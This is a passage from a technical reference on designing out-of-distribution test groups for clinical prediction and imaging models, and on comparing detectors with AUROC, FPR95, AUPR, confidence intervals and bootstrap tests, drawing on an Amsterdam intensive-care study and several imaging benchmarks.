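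The third type is a new or underrepresented disease. No hospital has records of a disease that has not appeared yet, so developers withhold a known disease from the training data as a stand-in. The test is more useful if the stand-in resembles the disease they are worried about. For example, withholding influenza patients is a better test of a hospital's readiness for a new respiratory virus than withholding patients with broken hips.

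Developers can withhold whole classes of images from training. Abdi and colleagues trained on some classes of a collection and used the rest, often the rarer ones, as near-OOD images. Where a collection had only two classes, they trained on the healthy images and treated the diseased ones as OOD. They used images from the other collections as far-OOD images.

One version of a diffusion detector had an average AUROC of 0.83 for the withheld classes and 0.94 for the other collections. But when the ID images came from a COVID-19 collection, the AUROC was higher for the withheld class (0.89) than for the other collections (0.71). The label "far-OOD" reflects what a developer expects, and a far-OOD group may be harder to detect than a near-OOD group.

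### The Amsterdam intensive-care study

Zadorozhny and colleagues tried these ideas on the Amsterdam discharge task, which involves predicting death or readmission. The data had 58,142 rows, one per patient per day, from 15,753 patients. They used 56 features, 49 continuous and 7 categorical, most of which summarized the previous 24 hours. The split was 70% training, 15% validation and 15% testing.

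The comparison covered six detectors: an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder, PPCA, Local Outlier Factor, a normalizing flow and Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE). DUE feeds the features from a neural network into a Gaussian process, a statistical model meant to become less certain as inputs move away from the training data.

| Group | Type | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days before the last day in intensive care | Dynamic | Smaller for days further from discharge | AUROC rose with distance from discharge for every detector except DUE |
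| On a ventilator | Dynamic | 15,374 rows | Most detectors gave higher scores than to ID patients; the flow's overlapped least |
| On continuous haemofiltration, which replaces the kidneys' work | Dynamic | 1,610 rows | Same as for ventilated patients |
| Given norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure | Dynamic | 774 | Flow reached 0.97 to 0.98 across the two drug groups |
| Given enoximone, which strengthens the heartbeat | Dynamic | 57 | See norepinephrine |
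| Transferred to intensive or critical care at another hospital | Dynamic | 245 | Harder for most detectors than deaths |
| Transferred to another hospital, other departments | Dynamic | 456 | No AUROC stated in the text |
| Died in intensive care, with autopsy | Dynamic | 4 | Flow performed poorly |
| Died in intensive care, without autopsy | Dynamic | 6 | Easier for most detectors than transfers to another intensive-care unit |
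| Confirmed COVID-19 | New disease | 130 | Flow above 0.90; autoencoder, PPCA and variational autoencoder above 0.70 |
| Suspected COVID-19 | New disease | 140 | Flow above 0.90 |

The test of days before discharge has the clearest logic. Zadorozhny and colleagues trained the detectors on each patient's last day, then grouped the earlier days by how far the patient was from leaving. Patients generally become more like discharge candidates as they recover, so a good detector's AUROC should rise with the number of days before discharge. This happened for five of the six detectors, and the flow's AUROC was already close to perfect at four to five days. It did not happen for DUE, which is a reason to doubt that detector even without knowing what AUROC would be good enough.

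A gradual group like this is worth copying. When a detector scores 0.75 on a single group, developers may not know whether the detector is weak or the patients are nearly ordinary. If they test it on a series of groups that should become easier to detect, they can also check whether its scores rise in that order.

The two groups of patients who died are much less informative because they contain only four and six patients. Even the best detector's result would depend heavily on one or two unusual records, so any comparison of scores on these groups has to account for the margin of error. These ten deaths are better used as individual cases for a doctor to review.

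Zadorozhny and colleagues judged the flow and the variational autoencoder consistently good across the tests. A hospital with similar data could reasonably try both, but for several reasons the AUROCs may not predict how well either detector would work there.

### What the Amsterdam tests leave open

All the patients came from one hospital, so the results can't show whether the same detector would perform best elsewhere. The definition of an ID patient also changed between tests. In the test based on days before discharge, only the last day counted as ID. In the ventilator, drug and COVID-19 tests, every eligible day counted, which gave 40,923 rows. A patient who was breathing unaided five days before discharge was therefore OOD in one test and ID in others.

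This matters for the hospital's decision because the discharge model was trained only on data from patients' last day in the unit. A developer choosing a detector for that model should therefore compare every OOD group with the same ID group, eligible patients on their last day. Ventilated patients are probably easier to separate from people about to leave than from everybody else in the unit, so the AUROCs might rise.

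In the days-before-discharge test, the detector might recognise long-stay patients rather than patients who are not ready to go home. Only patients who stayed at least five days can contribute a record from five days before discharge, and they tend to be sicker than those who leave after a night. Time since admission was also one of the 56 features. A developer could check for this problem by comparing records from the earlier days with final-day records from other patients who stayed equally long. If the AUROC drops sharply, much of the original result came from length of stay.

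Zadorozhny and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes some knowledge of which groups the detector should flag. They could use COVID-19 patients as a test group because the disease had already arrived. Developers can reduce this problem by asking a colleague to choose a few groups and keep them hidden until the team has picked a detector. But the colleague can only choose groups they can think of, and Zhang and colleagues' proof means no finite list of groups can show that a detector will catch everything.

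### Other hospitals, later years and new scanners

Exclusion criteria describe patients. They say little about changes in equipment, staff or record-keeping, which need groups of their own.

Building a later-year group requires only admission dates. The developer trains the detector on the earlier years, holds out some patients from those years as the ID test set, and uses the most recent year as the OOD group. Zadorozhny and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinical models were much less accurate on data collected only a couple of years after their training data. If the hospital knows when it introduced a new laboratory machine or treatment protocol, splitting the data at that date is more informative than splitting at the start of a calendar year.

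Developers can imitate a move to another hospital by training on one data collection and testing on another, as Ulmer and colleagues did with MIMIC-III and eICU. Repeating the test with the collections swapped takes little extra work and shows whether a good score depends on which one was used for training. A hospital without a partner hospital can use a public collection, though matching the features takes work. Ulmer and colleagues kept only 14 measurements that both collections recorded.

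A hospital can group images by scanner using the information stored with each one. If it has four scanners, it can withhold all the images from one and retrain on the rest, but if it has only one, it has to borrow images from elsewhere. Vasiliuk and colleagues tested detectors for a lung-nodule model on 841 chest CTs from outside scanners. They started with 979 but removed scans with no marked nodules or fewer than 64 slices. This made the model's accuracy easier to measure, but a hospital might want its detector to flag the coarse scans with few slices, so it should consider keeping them in the test group.

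Scans of the wrong body part are the easiest test groups to collect. Vasiliuk and colleagues used 75 head CTs and 201 abdominal CTs. The abdominal group is realistic because hospital staff could well send an abdominal scan to a chest model by mistake, and it is fairly hard because abdominal and chest scans overlap at the base of the lungs. IHF, a brightness-based detector, separated the head scans perfectly and the abdominal scans with an AUROC of 0.89.

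### Damaged records and images

Developers can make OOD cases by damaging copies of ID test records. The damaged and undamaged groups then contain the same people, so differences between patients or hospitals can't explain why the detector scores the groups differently, as they could if developers collected new patients.

To imitate errors, Ulmer and colleagues picked one feature at random, multiplied it by a factor in every test record and compared the altered records with the originals. They repeated this for 100 features at each factor and averaged the AUROCs. Increasing the factor serves the same purpose as moving further from discharge, since a bigger error should be easier to detect.

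A developer who repeats the test should multiply the original measurement, before the software standardizes it. Suppose the training patients' heart rates average 80 with a standard deviation of 16, and a test patient has a heart rate of 84, or 0.25 standard deviations above average. Multiplying the original value by 10 gives 840, which is impossible and 47.5 standard deviations above average. Multiplying the standardized value by 10 gives only 2.5 standard deviations, equivalent to a heart rate of 120, which is fairly fast but gives no reason to expect an alarm.

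Changing one feature at a time is also unrealistic when several features come from the same measurement. Ulmer and colleagues described each measurement with six statistics over each of seven stretches of time, giving 42 features. If a laboratory started reporting glucose in different units, the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation would change in all seven stretches, altering 28 features, while the skew and the number of measurements would stay the same. A detector that misses a change in one of 588 features might detect a change in 28, so testing one feature at a time could make it look worse than it would be in practice.

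The factor should match real errors. A factor of 1,000 is a useful check that the detector works at all, but a rule that rejects impossible values would catch most such records. Recording a patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms turns 70 into 154, which is a believable weight. Such errors are harder to detect and could do more harm if the model uses the weight.

Tests should also reproduce how values go missing in practice. Arterial pH, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate usually come from the same blood sample, so a lost sample removes all three. Researchers can simulate this by deleting the three values together, then filling the gaps using the software the hospital will use. Deleting values at random would produce records that rarely occur in the hospital.

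For images, developers can look for real artefacts or simulate them. Wagner and colleagues built three groups of real artefacts, each from the same collection as the ID images:

| ID images | OOD group | Size of OOD group | AUROC, maximum softmax | AUROC, DIsoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays without support devices | With a pacemaker | 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Skin photographs without rulers | With a black ruler in the picture | 251 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
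| Breast ultrasound scans without text | With text on the image | 228 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Taking both groups from one collection removes many irrelevant differences, but others can remain. For example, people with pacemakers tend to be older and to have more heart disease, so a detector might respond to an enlarged heart instead of the device. A developer could match the groups by age and diagnosis, or paste text or a ruler onto in-distribution images and compare each image with its original.

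Simulated damage can favour a detector that was trained on something similar. Vasiliuk and colleagues altered small regions of their scans by blurring them, adding noise or changing the contrast. MOOD-1, which is trained to find artificial anomalies, had the lowest false-positive rate of all the detectors on these images. However, its AUROC was only 0.48 for MRI scans with simulated patient movement and 0.24 for those with simulated herringbone artefacts, which are stripes caused by errors in the raw scanner data. Vasiliuk and colleagues say that no imaging process produces the local damage, so they consider success at detecting it clinically worthless.

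The distortions also varied in severity over five levels, from barely noticeable to heavy. IHF responded at the mildest level, while entropy became useful only at the third. Testing only heavily distorted images would have hidden this difference.

### Is the detector recognising the patient or the source?

A test group from outside the hospital differs from the training data in its software, file format and preparation, as well as in its patients. A detector can get a near-perfect AUROC from the technical differences alone.

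In the Amsterdam study, the confirmed and suspected COVID-19 patients came from the same intensive-care unit as the other patients, but Zadorozhny and colleagues took the records for these two groups from the Dutch Data Warehouse, a separate collection set up for the pandemic. The flow had an AUROC above 0.90 on both groups. Some of the suspected patients may not have had COVID-19, so the flow could have been responding to severe breathing problems in general, to changes in care since the training data were collected, or to how the warehouse prepared its records. The published AUROCs don't show which of these explanations is right.

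The best way to check whether a detector responds to a disease or to the source of the data is to include a control group of ordinary patients from the same outside source. For instance, suppose a detector separates another hospital's pneumonia patients from the developer's own ID patients with an AUROC of 0.92, but separates that hospital's ordinary patients from the same ID patients with an AUROC of 0.90. If all three sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, the AUROC for separating the other hospital's two groups is only about 0.55, so the detector is responding mostly to the hospital and very little to pneumonia.

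The control group for the Amsterdam study would be patients without COVID-19 who were in the unit during the same months and whose records were prepared in the same way as the COVID-19 patients' records.

Matching the groups before testing also helps. From 774 glioblastoma patients, Vasiliuk and colleagues chose 262 whose scans had the same scanner model and type of contrast-enhanced image as the training data. They couldn't do this for the healthy brains, which were scanned on different scanners without a contrast agent, so a detector could separate them using those differences alone rather than the absence of a tumour.

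Even after matching, IHF separated the glioblastoma scans perfectly. Either the tumours changed the brightness enough for IHF to detect them, or other differences between the collections remained.

IHF is therefore useful even if nobody intends to deploy it. When such a crude method gets an AUROC of 1.00, the test group can't show whether a more sophisticated detector has learned anything about anatomy. Vasiliuk and colleagues recommend using simple methods to find these shortcuts before comparing detectors. For records, developers could do the same with a detector that uses only the number of measurements and which values are missing.

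The surest way to avoid a difference in source is to take both groups from the same place. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) did this with everyday photographs in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They searched the ImageNet validation set, the 50,000 photographs that researchers normally use as ID, for pictures that showed none of the 1,000 official classes, and used these as OOD images. Every combination of model and detector they tried had a false-positive rate of at least 51% at the 95% setting. The leading model's best rate was 3.8 times lower on an earlier benchmark whose OOD images came from elsewhere.

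The comparison exaggerates the effect of the source, because human labellers had originally mislabelled these photographs, so they were bound to be difficult. It is still a good reason to distrust a detector tested only on images from outside the dataset.

### Patients who appear on both sides

The Amsterdam data have an average of 3.7 rows per patient. Splitting the rows at random can put one day of a patient's data in the training set and the next day in the ID test set. The two days will look very similar, so the detector will give the second day a lower novelty score than it would give data from a new patient.

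Testing on patients who also appear in the training data can inflate the AUROC. Suppose the novelty score is the distance to the nearest training record. Three new ID patients score 2, 3 and 4, and three OOD patients score 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The OOD patient has the higher score in six of the nine possible ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. If the training data also contains a record from another day for each ID patient, at a distance of 1, all three ID scores fall to 1 and the AUROC rises to 1.00, although the detector has not improved.

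Zadorozhny and colleagues give the percentages they used to split the data but don't say whether they kept each patient's rows together. Developers can keep them together by assigning patients, instead of rows, to the training and test sets. They should also report how many patients each group contains, because the 15,374 ventilated rows come from far fewer independent cases.

In a dynamic group, the same patient can have both OOD and ID days, as when a ventilated patient later recovers. If the ID days are in the training data, the detector will already have been trained on the patient's age, sex and long-term conditions, which makes the OOD days harder to detect. This overlap is realistic for a hospital that will keep retraining its detector on recent patients. But most detectors will be used on new patients, so no patient in the OOD group should appear in their training data.

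Public image collections with different names can contain the same images. Islam and colleagues used chest X-rays from the RSNA collection as ID images and NIH X-rays with other findings as OOD images. They first removed any NIH images that were also in the RSNA set. An image left in both sets would be labeled both ID and OOD, so no detector could classify both copies correctly. Searching for identical files finds only exact copies, so developers should also look for images that remain nearly identical after resizing.

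### The splitting variable and its substitutes

If a developer trains a detector on patients under 70, uses older patients as the OOD group, and keeps age as an input, a high AUROC may show only that the detector can detect ages of 70 or more. A simple age threshold could do this without error. Keeping age is still realistic, since the deployed detector will have it. Removing age tests whether the detector can detect the other ways in which older patients differ, which better prepares it for groups that no single variable identifies. It makes sense to run the test both with and without age.

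Removing the variable that defines a test group is not always enough, because other features can reveal it. Zadorozhny and colleagues point out that none of their features directly recorded whether a patient was on a ventilator or haemofiltration, so the detectors had to infer it. But the features included tidal volume (the amount of air in each breath), which staff mostly read off a ventilator, and the concentration of oxygen the patient was breathing in. These two features may have made ventilated patients much easier to detect.

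To find such substitutes, developers can use each feature alone as a novelty score and calculate its AUROC in both directions. If one feature does about as well as the whole detector, they should remove it and test again. This finds only features that work on their own, so a doctor should also read the list of features.

### Groups with the wrong members

Hospital codes and dataset labels contain mistakes, so some members of an OOD group may be ID. Rozumnyi and colleagues started with 2,597 photographs that earlier annotators had not assigned to any ImageNet class. Two reviewers examined each one independently, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They confirmed that 655 showed something outside the 1,000 classes, found that 962 contained one of the classes, and could not decide about the other 980.

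Misplaced ID patients push the AUROC towards 0.5. If a share c of the group is really ID, and A is the AUROC for the true OOD patients, the measured value is

A<sub>measured</sub> = (1 − c)A + 0.5c.

With A = 0.95 and c = 0.4, the measured AUROC is 0.77, so a developer might reject an excellent detector because of bad labels. Doctors can't practically check thousands of records, but they can review a random sample of 50 from each group to estimate c, and look more closely at the members with the lowest novelty scores. Removing only the low scorers would inflate the AUROC whether or not their labels were wrong. Any rule for removing patients has to apply regardless of their scores.

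### Too many easy groups

People often test a chest model's detector on limb X-rays because they are easy to find and choosing them takes no medical judgement. Almost any reasonable detector will reject them, so they do little to distinguish good detectors from bad ones. Islam and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 1.00 on everyday photographs sent to a chest X-ray model, but no higher than 0.66 on chest X-rays with unfamiliar findings. The average of the two could be as high as 0.83, which would hide the poor result on unfamiliar findings, the more important of the two tests.

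Wagner and colleagues found a similar result on tissue images, with an average AUROC of 0.98 for far-OOD groups and 0.69 for near-OOD groups. Far-OOD groups are still worth including, because people do send the wrong images and a detector that accepts an image of a hand as one of a chest is unusable. They work best as a minimum requirement, with near-OOD groups used to choose between the detectors that pass.

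To check whether the test groups are hard enough, developers can count how many the simplest baseline separates from the ID patients with an AUROC above, say, 0.95. If it separates nearly all of them, the list needs harder groups, preferably from the same hospital, scanner and period as the ID patients.

### A template for the test plan

Developers should write down what each test group is for before they see any scores. Otherwise they may dismiss a group as unrealistic because their favourite detector failed on it. The plan below covers the Amsterdam discharge model and a lung-nodule model, and gives group sizes from the studies where available.

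| Group | Source | Size | Expected harm if missed | Desired response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Discharge model* | | | | |
| Patients on a ventilator | Excluded days at the same hospital | 15,374 rows; count the patients too | A risk that answers a question nobody should be asking | Withhold the prediction |
| New respiratory disease | COVID-19 records, or withheld influenza patients | 130 with confirmed COVID-19 | Risk too low because the illness follows an unfamiliar course | Withhold the prediction and leave the decision to a doctor |
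| Control for the row above | Other patients from the same months and the same software | At least as many as in the disease group | None, if the model still works for them | No more flags than for ID patients |
| Most recent year | Eligible patients, split by admission date | All of them | Gradual loss of accuracy | Keep showing predictions, but warn the maintainer if the share of flags rises |
| Glucose in the wrong units | Altered copies of the ID test records | About 2,350, if 15% of patients are for testing | A wrong risk for every patient | Block predictions and repair the data feed |
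| *Lung-nodule model* | | | | |
| New scanner | Outside scans, or one of the hospital's own scanners withheld | 841 outside scans | Missed or false nodules | Send to a radiologist, and check whether the model needs retraining |
| Abdominal CT | Public collection or the hospital's archive | 201 | False nodules in the wrong organ | Reject the scan and ask for the right one |
| Unfamiliar chest disease | Withheld diagnosis from the same scanners | Depends on the archive | A blank outline that a doctor takes to mean a healthy lung | Send to a radiologist without the outline |

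## How should detectors' scores be compared?

A detector with a higher AUROC can perform worse at the threshold a hospital would use, and many of the differences between scores in a typical study are no larger than chance would produce. Most studies that test several detectors on several groups still report AUROCs, and Zadorozhny and colleagues compared their six detectors on AUROC alone.

### What the AUROC hides

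Suppose two detectors give ID patients novelty scores that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For OOD patients, detector A's scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while detector B's have a mean of 1.265 and a standard deviation of 1. With normal distributions, the AUROC is

Φ((μ<sub>OOD</sub> − μ<sub>ID</sub>) / √(σ<sub>ID</sub>² + σ<sub>OOD</sub>²)),

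where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. This gives Φ(2/√5) for A and Φ(1.265/√2) for B, and both equal 0.81. Their miss rates are nevertheless very different:

| False-alarm rate | OOD cases A misses | OOD cases B misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56% | 86% |
| 5% | 43% | 65% |
| 10% | 36% | 51% |
| 30% | 23% | 23% |
| 50% | 16% | 10% |
| 90% | 5% | 0.5% |

A is clearly better for a hospital that can tolerate false alarms on 5% of its ordinary patients. B catches more OOD cases only at false-alarm rates above 30%, where few hospitals would run it. The AUROC doesn't show this because it averages the share of OOD cases caught over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, and only a twentieth of that range lies at or below 5%. Vasiliuk and colleagues also object that most of the AUROC comes from thresholds that would reject too many ordinary scans, since they expect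 OOD cases to be far rarer than ID cases. They suggest measuring the miss rate at a threshold that keeps 95% of ID cases, or averaging it over all the thresholds that keep at least that many.

The AUROC also ignores the size of the gap between the scores of ID and OOD cases, because it depends only on the scores' order. Two detectors can both reach 1.00 even if one leaves a wide gap and the other leaves almost none. With a narrow gap, a slightly misplaced threshold produces many mistakes. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) describe this weakness in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* and propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). This measure puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over every threshold, so lower is better. Two of their simulated detectors had a perfect AUROC but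 AUTCs of 0.05 and 0.43.

The concern is reasonable, but AUTC is a poor way to rank medical detectors. Averaged over all thresholds, the false-alarm rate is simply the mean score of the ID cases, and the miss rate is 1 minus the mean score of the OOD cases. So

AUTC = ½(1 + mean ID score − mean OOD score),

and anything that stretches the scale changes it. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, part of a Python library for testing detectors, sets the scale by the lowest and highest scores in the test. Take a detector whose scores run from 0 to 100, with a mean of 10 for ID patients and 90 for 100 OOD patients. Its AUTC is 0.10. If one OOD patient with a score of 90 instead has a corrupted record and scores 10,000, the AUTC rises to 0.49, about the same as guessing, although the detector has separated the two groups at least as well as before. Mahalanobis distances often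 have extreme values like this. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that transforming the scores changes the AUTC. Their plot of the false-alarm rate and miss rate against the threshold is more useful, because a developer can see how quickly each one changes near the threshold they have in mind.

### The two meanings of "FPR at 95%"

Many papers report the AUROC along with the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, usually written FPR@95 or FPR95. If OOD cases are treated as the positives, FPR95 is the share of ID cases flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD cases. If ID cases are treated as the positives, it is the share of OOD cases missed when the detector lets 95% of ID cases through.

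These figures are 0.90 and 0.43 for detector A, and both are 0.65 for detector B. B therefore looks better by the share of ID cases flagged, and A by the share of OOD cases missed. Anyone who copies A's figure from one paper and B's from another could reach either conclusion.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both conventions in the literature, along with papers that never say which one they use. Software differs too. The wording and code of the works below imply these meanings:

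- **ID cases flagged when 95% of OOD cases are caught.** Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, define OOD cases as positive. The pytorch-ood code does the same, as do the default settings of a library from deel-ai.
- **OOD cases missed when 95% of ID cases are kept.** Vasiliuk and colleagues define it this way in words, and the Python library detectors labels ID cases 1 and OOD cases 0. Krumpl and colleagues speak of a threshold that retains ID samples at a 95% true-positive rate, which fits this meaning. So does the term "ID-anchored" that Rozumnyi and colleagues use for their threshold.
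- **Unclear or left to the user.** Azizmalayeri and colleagues don't name the positive class. Torch Uncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.classification.fpr* makes the user state it.

Gutbrod and colleagues probably use FPR@95 to mean the share of ID cases flagged as OOD when 95% of OOD cases are detected, since their code extends OpenOOD's. But they describe it as the false-positive rate when 95% of the ID data is correctly classified. Because they call OOD cases positive, that rate would be 5% for every detector, whereas their published averages range from 12% to 93%.

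A developer can find out what a piece of software computes by giving it several thousand random scores drawn from detector A's two distributions. A result near 0.90 means it computes the share of ID cases flagged, and one near 0.43 means it computes the share of OOD cases missed. If the result matches neither, the software may be written for detectors that give ID cases higher scores.

The share of OOD cases missed is the better measure for choosing a hospital's detector, because a hospital runs its detector at a single threshold. A threshold that keeps 95% of ID cases is the same for every test group, whereas catching 95% of OOD cases requires a different threshold for each group. Detector A would need a threshold of −1.29 for the group above, but 2.36 for an easier group whose scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. In a small group, the share of ID cases flagged also depends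 on very few patients. With four OOD patients, catching at least 95% means catching all four, so the one with the lowest score determines the result.

Plain names would prevent the confusion. "Miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate" has only one meaning.

### Why precision-recall area depends on the test set

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD cases that are flagged. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarizes both over all thresholds. Developers sometimes prefer AUPR when OOD cases are rare, but it changes with the share of OOD cases in the test set, even if the detector's scores for each kind of patient stay the same.

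The ten patients from the start of this reference show the effect. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.80. To calculate the AUPR, go down the list from the highest score, note the precision each time an OOD patient appears, and average these values. The five precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/8, which average 0.84. Now replace each ID patient with ten identical ones:

| Test set | AUROC | AUPR, OOD as positive | AUPR, ID as positive |
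|---|---|---|---|
| 5 OOD and 5 ID patients | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 5 OOD and 50 ID patients | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.98 |

The same detector's AUPR can be mediocre or almost perfect, depending on which class counts as positive. Gutbrod and colleagues combine the two AUPRs by taking their harmonic mean. This doesn't solve the problem, because in the example the harmonic mean still falls from 0.84 to 0.69.

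Two detectors' AUPRs can be compared if they come from the same test set, but not if they come from test groups of different sizes. An AUPR also predicts how trustworthy a hospital's alarms will be only if the test set has the same share of OOD cases as the hospital. Vasiliuk and colleagues point out that this share is unknown. Reporting the false-alarm rate and miss rate is easier, and anyone can use them to calculate the precision for whatever share they expect. At a 5% false-alarm rate, detector A's precision is 92% if half of the patients are OOD and 10% if one in 100 is.

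### How far chance can move an AUROC

An AUROC from a small group of patients is only a rough estimate. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a widely used formula for its standard error in 1982. For an AUROC of A, with n<sub>O</sub> OOD patients and n<sub>I</sub> ID patients, it is

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n<sub>O</sub> − 1)(Q<sub>1</sub> − A²) + (n<sub>I</sub> − 1)(Q<sub>2</sub> − A²)] / (n<sub>O</sub>n<sub>I</sub>)},

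with Q<sub>1</sub> = A/(2 − A) and Q<sub>2</sub> = 2A²/(1 + A). Q<sub>1</sub> estimates the probability that two random OOD patients both outscore one ID patient, and Q<sub>2</sub> the probability that one OOD patient outscores two ID patients.

At an AUROC of 0.80 and with 2,350 ID patients, roughly the size of the Amsterdam test set, the standard error is 0.13 for a group of four OOD patients and 0.02 for a group of 130. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 0.75 to 0.85 for the group of 130. For the group of four, it runs from 0.54 to 1.06, but an AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the formula is no longer reliable. Even with an unlimited number of ID patients, the standard error for the group of four would stay at 0.13, because each OOD patient contributes a quarter of the AUROC.

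For very small groups, it is better to fix the threshold in advance, count the misses and calculate an exact binomial interval. This interval contains every miss rate that is reasonably consistent with the observed count. If a detector misses none of four patients, the 95% interval for its true miss rate runs from 0 to 60%. If it misses one of the four, the interval runs from 0.6% to 81%. If it misses none of 130, the upper limit is 2.8%. These calculations have to count patients rather than rows.

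### Training runs and patients

In published tables, the ± in a figure such as 0.80 ± 0.01 usually measures variation between training runs, not the sampling error described above. Neural networks start from random weights, so training the same detector twice gives slightly different scores. Zadorozhny and colleagues averaged five runs, but used the same 130 patients with confirmed COVID-19 each time, so the variation between runs doesn't show how much the score would change with different patients.

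Azizmalayeri and colleagues also re-split their data into training and test sets for each of their five runs. Their ± figures therefore reflect some variation between patients, but all five runs drew on the same pool of people, so they can't show how much the results would change with new patients. They do show how stable each detector's training is. When detectors trained on MIMIC-IV were used to detect eICU patients, the normalizing flow's AUROC varied by about 0.075 between runs, while the autoencoder's varied by less than 0.001.

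Small design choices can also affect detectors' results. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski compared three variations of the same image-network architectures in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* and found that the detectors' results were unstable across them.

The kind of variation a developer needs to know about depends on how the hospital will use the detector. If the hospital will deploy one trained detector, the developer should test that copy and calculate the uncertainty in its score that comes from the sample of test patients. If the hospital expects to retrain the detector every year, variation between training runs also matters, and a detector that scores slightly worse on average but varies much less between runs may be preferable.

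### Comparing two detectors on the same patients

One detector can be better than another even if their confidence intervals overlap. Both detectors score the same patients, so an unusually easy set of patients tends to raise both AUROCs. If each AUROC has a standard error of SE and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference is SE × √(2(1 − ρ)). With an SE of 0.024 and no correlation, this is 0.034, so a gap of 0.04 between the AUROCs could easily be chance. A correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 0.015, which makes the same gap fairly strong evidence that one detector is better.

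A paired bootstrap takes account of the correlation without a formula:

1. Score every test patient with both detectors.
2. Draw patients at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many as the original. Draw ID and OOD patients separately. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Calculate both detectors' AUROCs on this sample and subtract one from the other. For miss rates at a 5% false-alarm rate, work out each threshold again from the sample's ID patients.
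4. Repeat this about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

The bootstrap has to resample patients, keeping all of each patient's records together. Drawing the 15,374 ventilated rows one by one would treat a patient's ten days on a ventilator as ten people and make the interval too narrow. If some patients have both ID and OOD days, developers should draw from a single list of patients and use all the days of each patient drawn. For tissue images, the unit to resample might be the slide, but with only five slides no bootstrap is very trustworthy.

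The bootstrap also fails for very small groups. Four OOD patients can form only 35 different bootstrap samples. If all four score higher than every ID patient, every sample has an AUROC of 1.00 and the confidence interval has zero width, even though the true miss rate could be high.

Developers can instead count the patients on whom two detectors disagree. Suppose that of 130 COVID-19 patients, 12 are flagged only by detector A and 3 only by detector B. If the detectors were equally good, each of these 15 disagreements would be a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen 3.5% of the time. Patients whom both detectors flag or both miss don't affect the test.

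A result with a probability of 3.5% is weaker evidence if the developers ran many such tests. Six detectors form 15 pairs, which makes 150 comparisons on ten test groups. If all the detectors were equally good, about seven or eight comparisons would fall below the usual 5% limit by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of comparisons, giving 0.03% here. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest probability with 5%/150, the next smallest with 5%/149, and so on, stopping at the first one above its limit. Developers lose much less power if they decide beforehand to make only a few comparisons, for instance each detector against the simple baseline on the two most important groups.

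Choosing the detector with the highest score also exaggerates its performance. If 24 detectors all had a true AUROC of 0.80 and independent errors with a standard error of 0.024, the highest measured AUROC would average about 0.85. In practice the errors are correlated, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. To get a fair estimate, developers need to test the chosen detector again on patients whose data weren't used to choose it.

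### Tuning on the groups used for testing

Most detectors have settings, such as the number of neighbours or the layer of the network to use. If developers choose these by trying them on the OOD test groups, the test results will be better than the hospital can expect in use. Some of the gain is luck with the particular patients, as it is when choosing the best-scoring detector. The rest comes from fitting the detector to the kinds of shift in the test, and testing on more patients with the same kinds of shift wouldn't reveal this.

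Here are invented AUROCs for a Mahalanobis detector that can use an early or a late layer:

| Layer | New disease | New scanner | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Late | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

A developer who picks the better layer for each kind of shift reports an average score of 0.87, which no single detector can achieve. If the developer has to use one layer for all three kinds, the early layer is better, with an average of 0.78. But the hospital wants to know how well the detector will do on a kind of shift that nobody used for tuning. To estimate this, the developer leaves out one kind at a time and chooses the layer using the other two. When the new disease is left out, the developer chooses the early layer, which scores only 0.60 on it. When the new scanner is left out, the developer chooses the late layer, which scores 0.65. When noise is left out,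 the developer chooses the early layer again, which scores 0.80. The average of these three scores is 0.68.

Shifts with the same cause have to be left out of tuning together. Confirmed and suspected COVID-19 are one kind of shift, and two scanners from the same manufacturer might be as well. Patients on a ventilator and patients given norepinephrine overlap so heavily that tuning on one group would largely mean tuning on the other.

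According to Zhang, Yang and colleagues, several well-known earlier papers chose settings using the test data. OpenOOD v1.5 instead uses separate validation images, from classes that do not appear in the OOD tests. The previous version of OpenOOD had a worse problem, because some detectors were trained on OOD images from classes that later appeared in the tests. Its developers now say that this turned the task into ordinary classification. OpenMIBOOD's tuning images come from the same OOD datasets as its test images. This helps avoid settings that only work well on particular images, but the settings can still be fitted to the kind of shift being tested.

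Figures from Krumpl and colleagues suggest how large the effect of tuning on OOD data might be. MDSEns, which learns its layer weights from OOD examples, averaged 0.984 on OpenMIBOOD but 0.544 on ImageNet photographs. The images and the network also differ between the two benchmarks, so tuning can't explain the whole gap. Krumpl and colleagues' own detector, PRISM, uses no OOD images for fitting and averaged 0.949 on OpenMIBOOD and 0.900 on the ImageNet photographs.

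PRISM also shows that choosing a formula is a kind of tuning. Its formula multiplies two distances, one of which is measured outside the main directions of the training data. On the medical images, that distance alone would have done slightly better than the product, with an AUROC of 0.957. On ImageNet, its AUROC was only 0.764. Simplifying the formula to that distance after seeing the medical results would have raised the AUROC by 0.009 on the medical images but lowered it by 0.135 on ImageNet.

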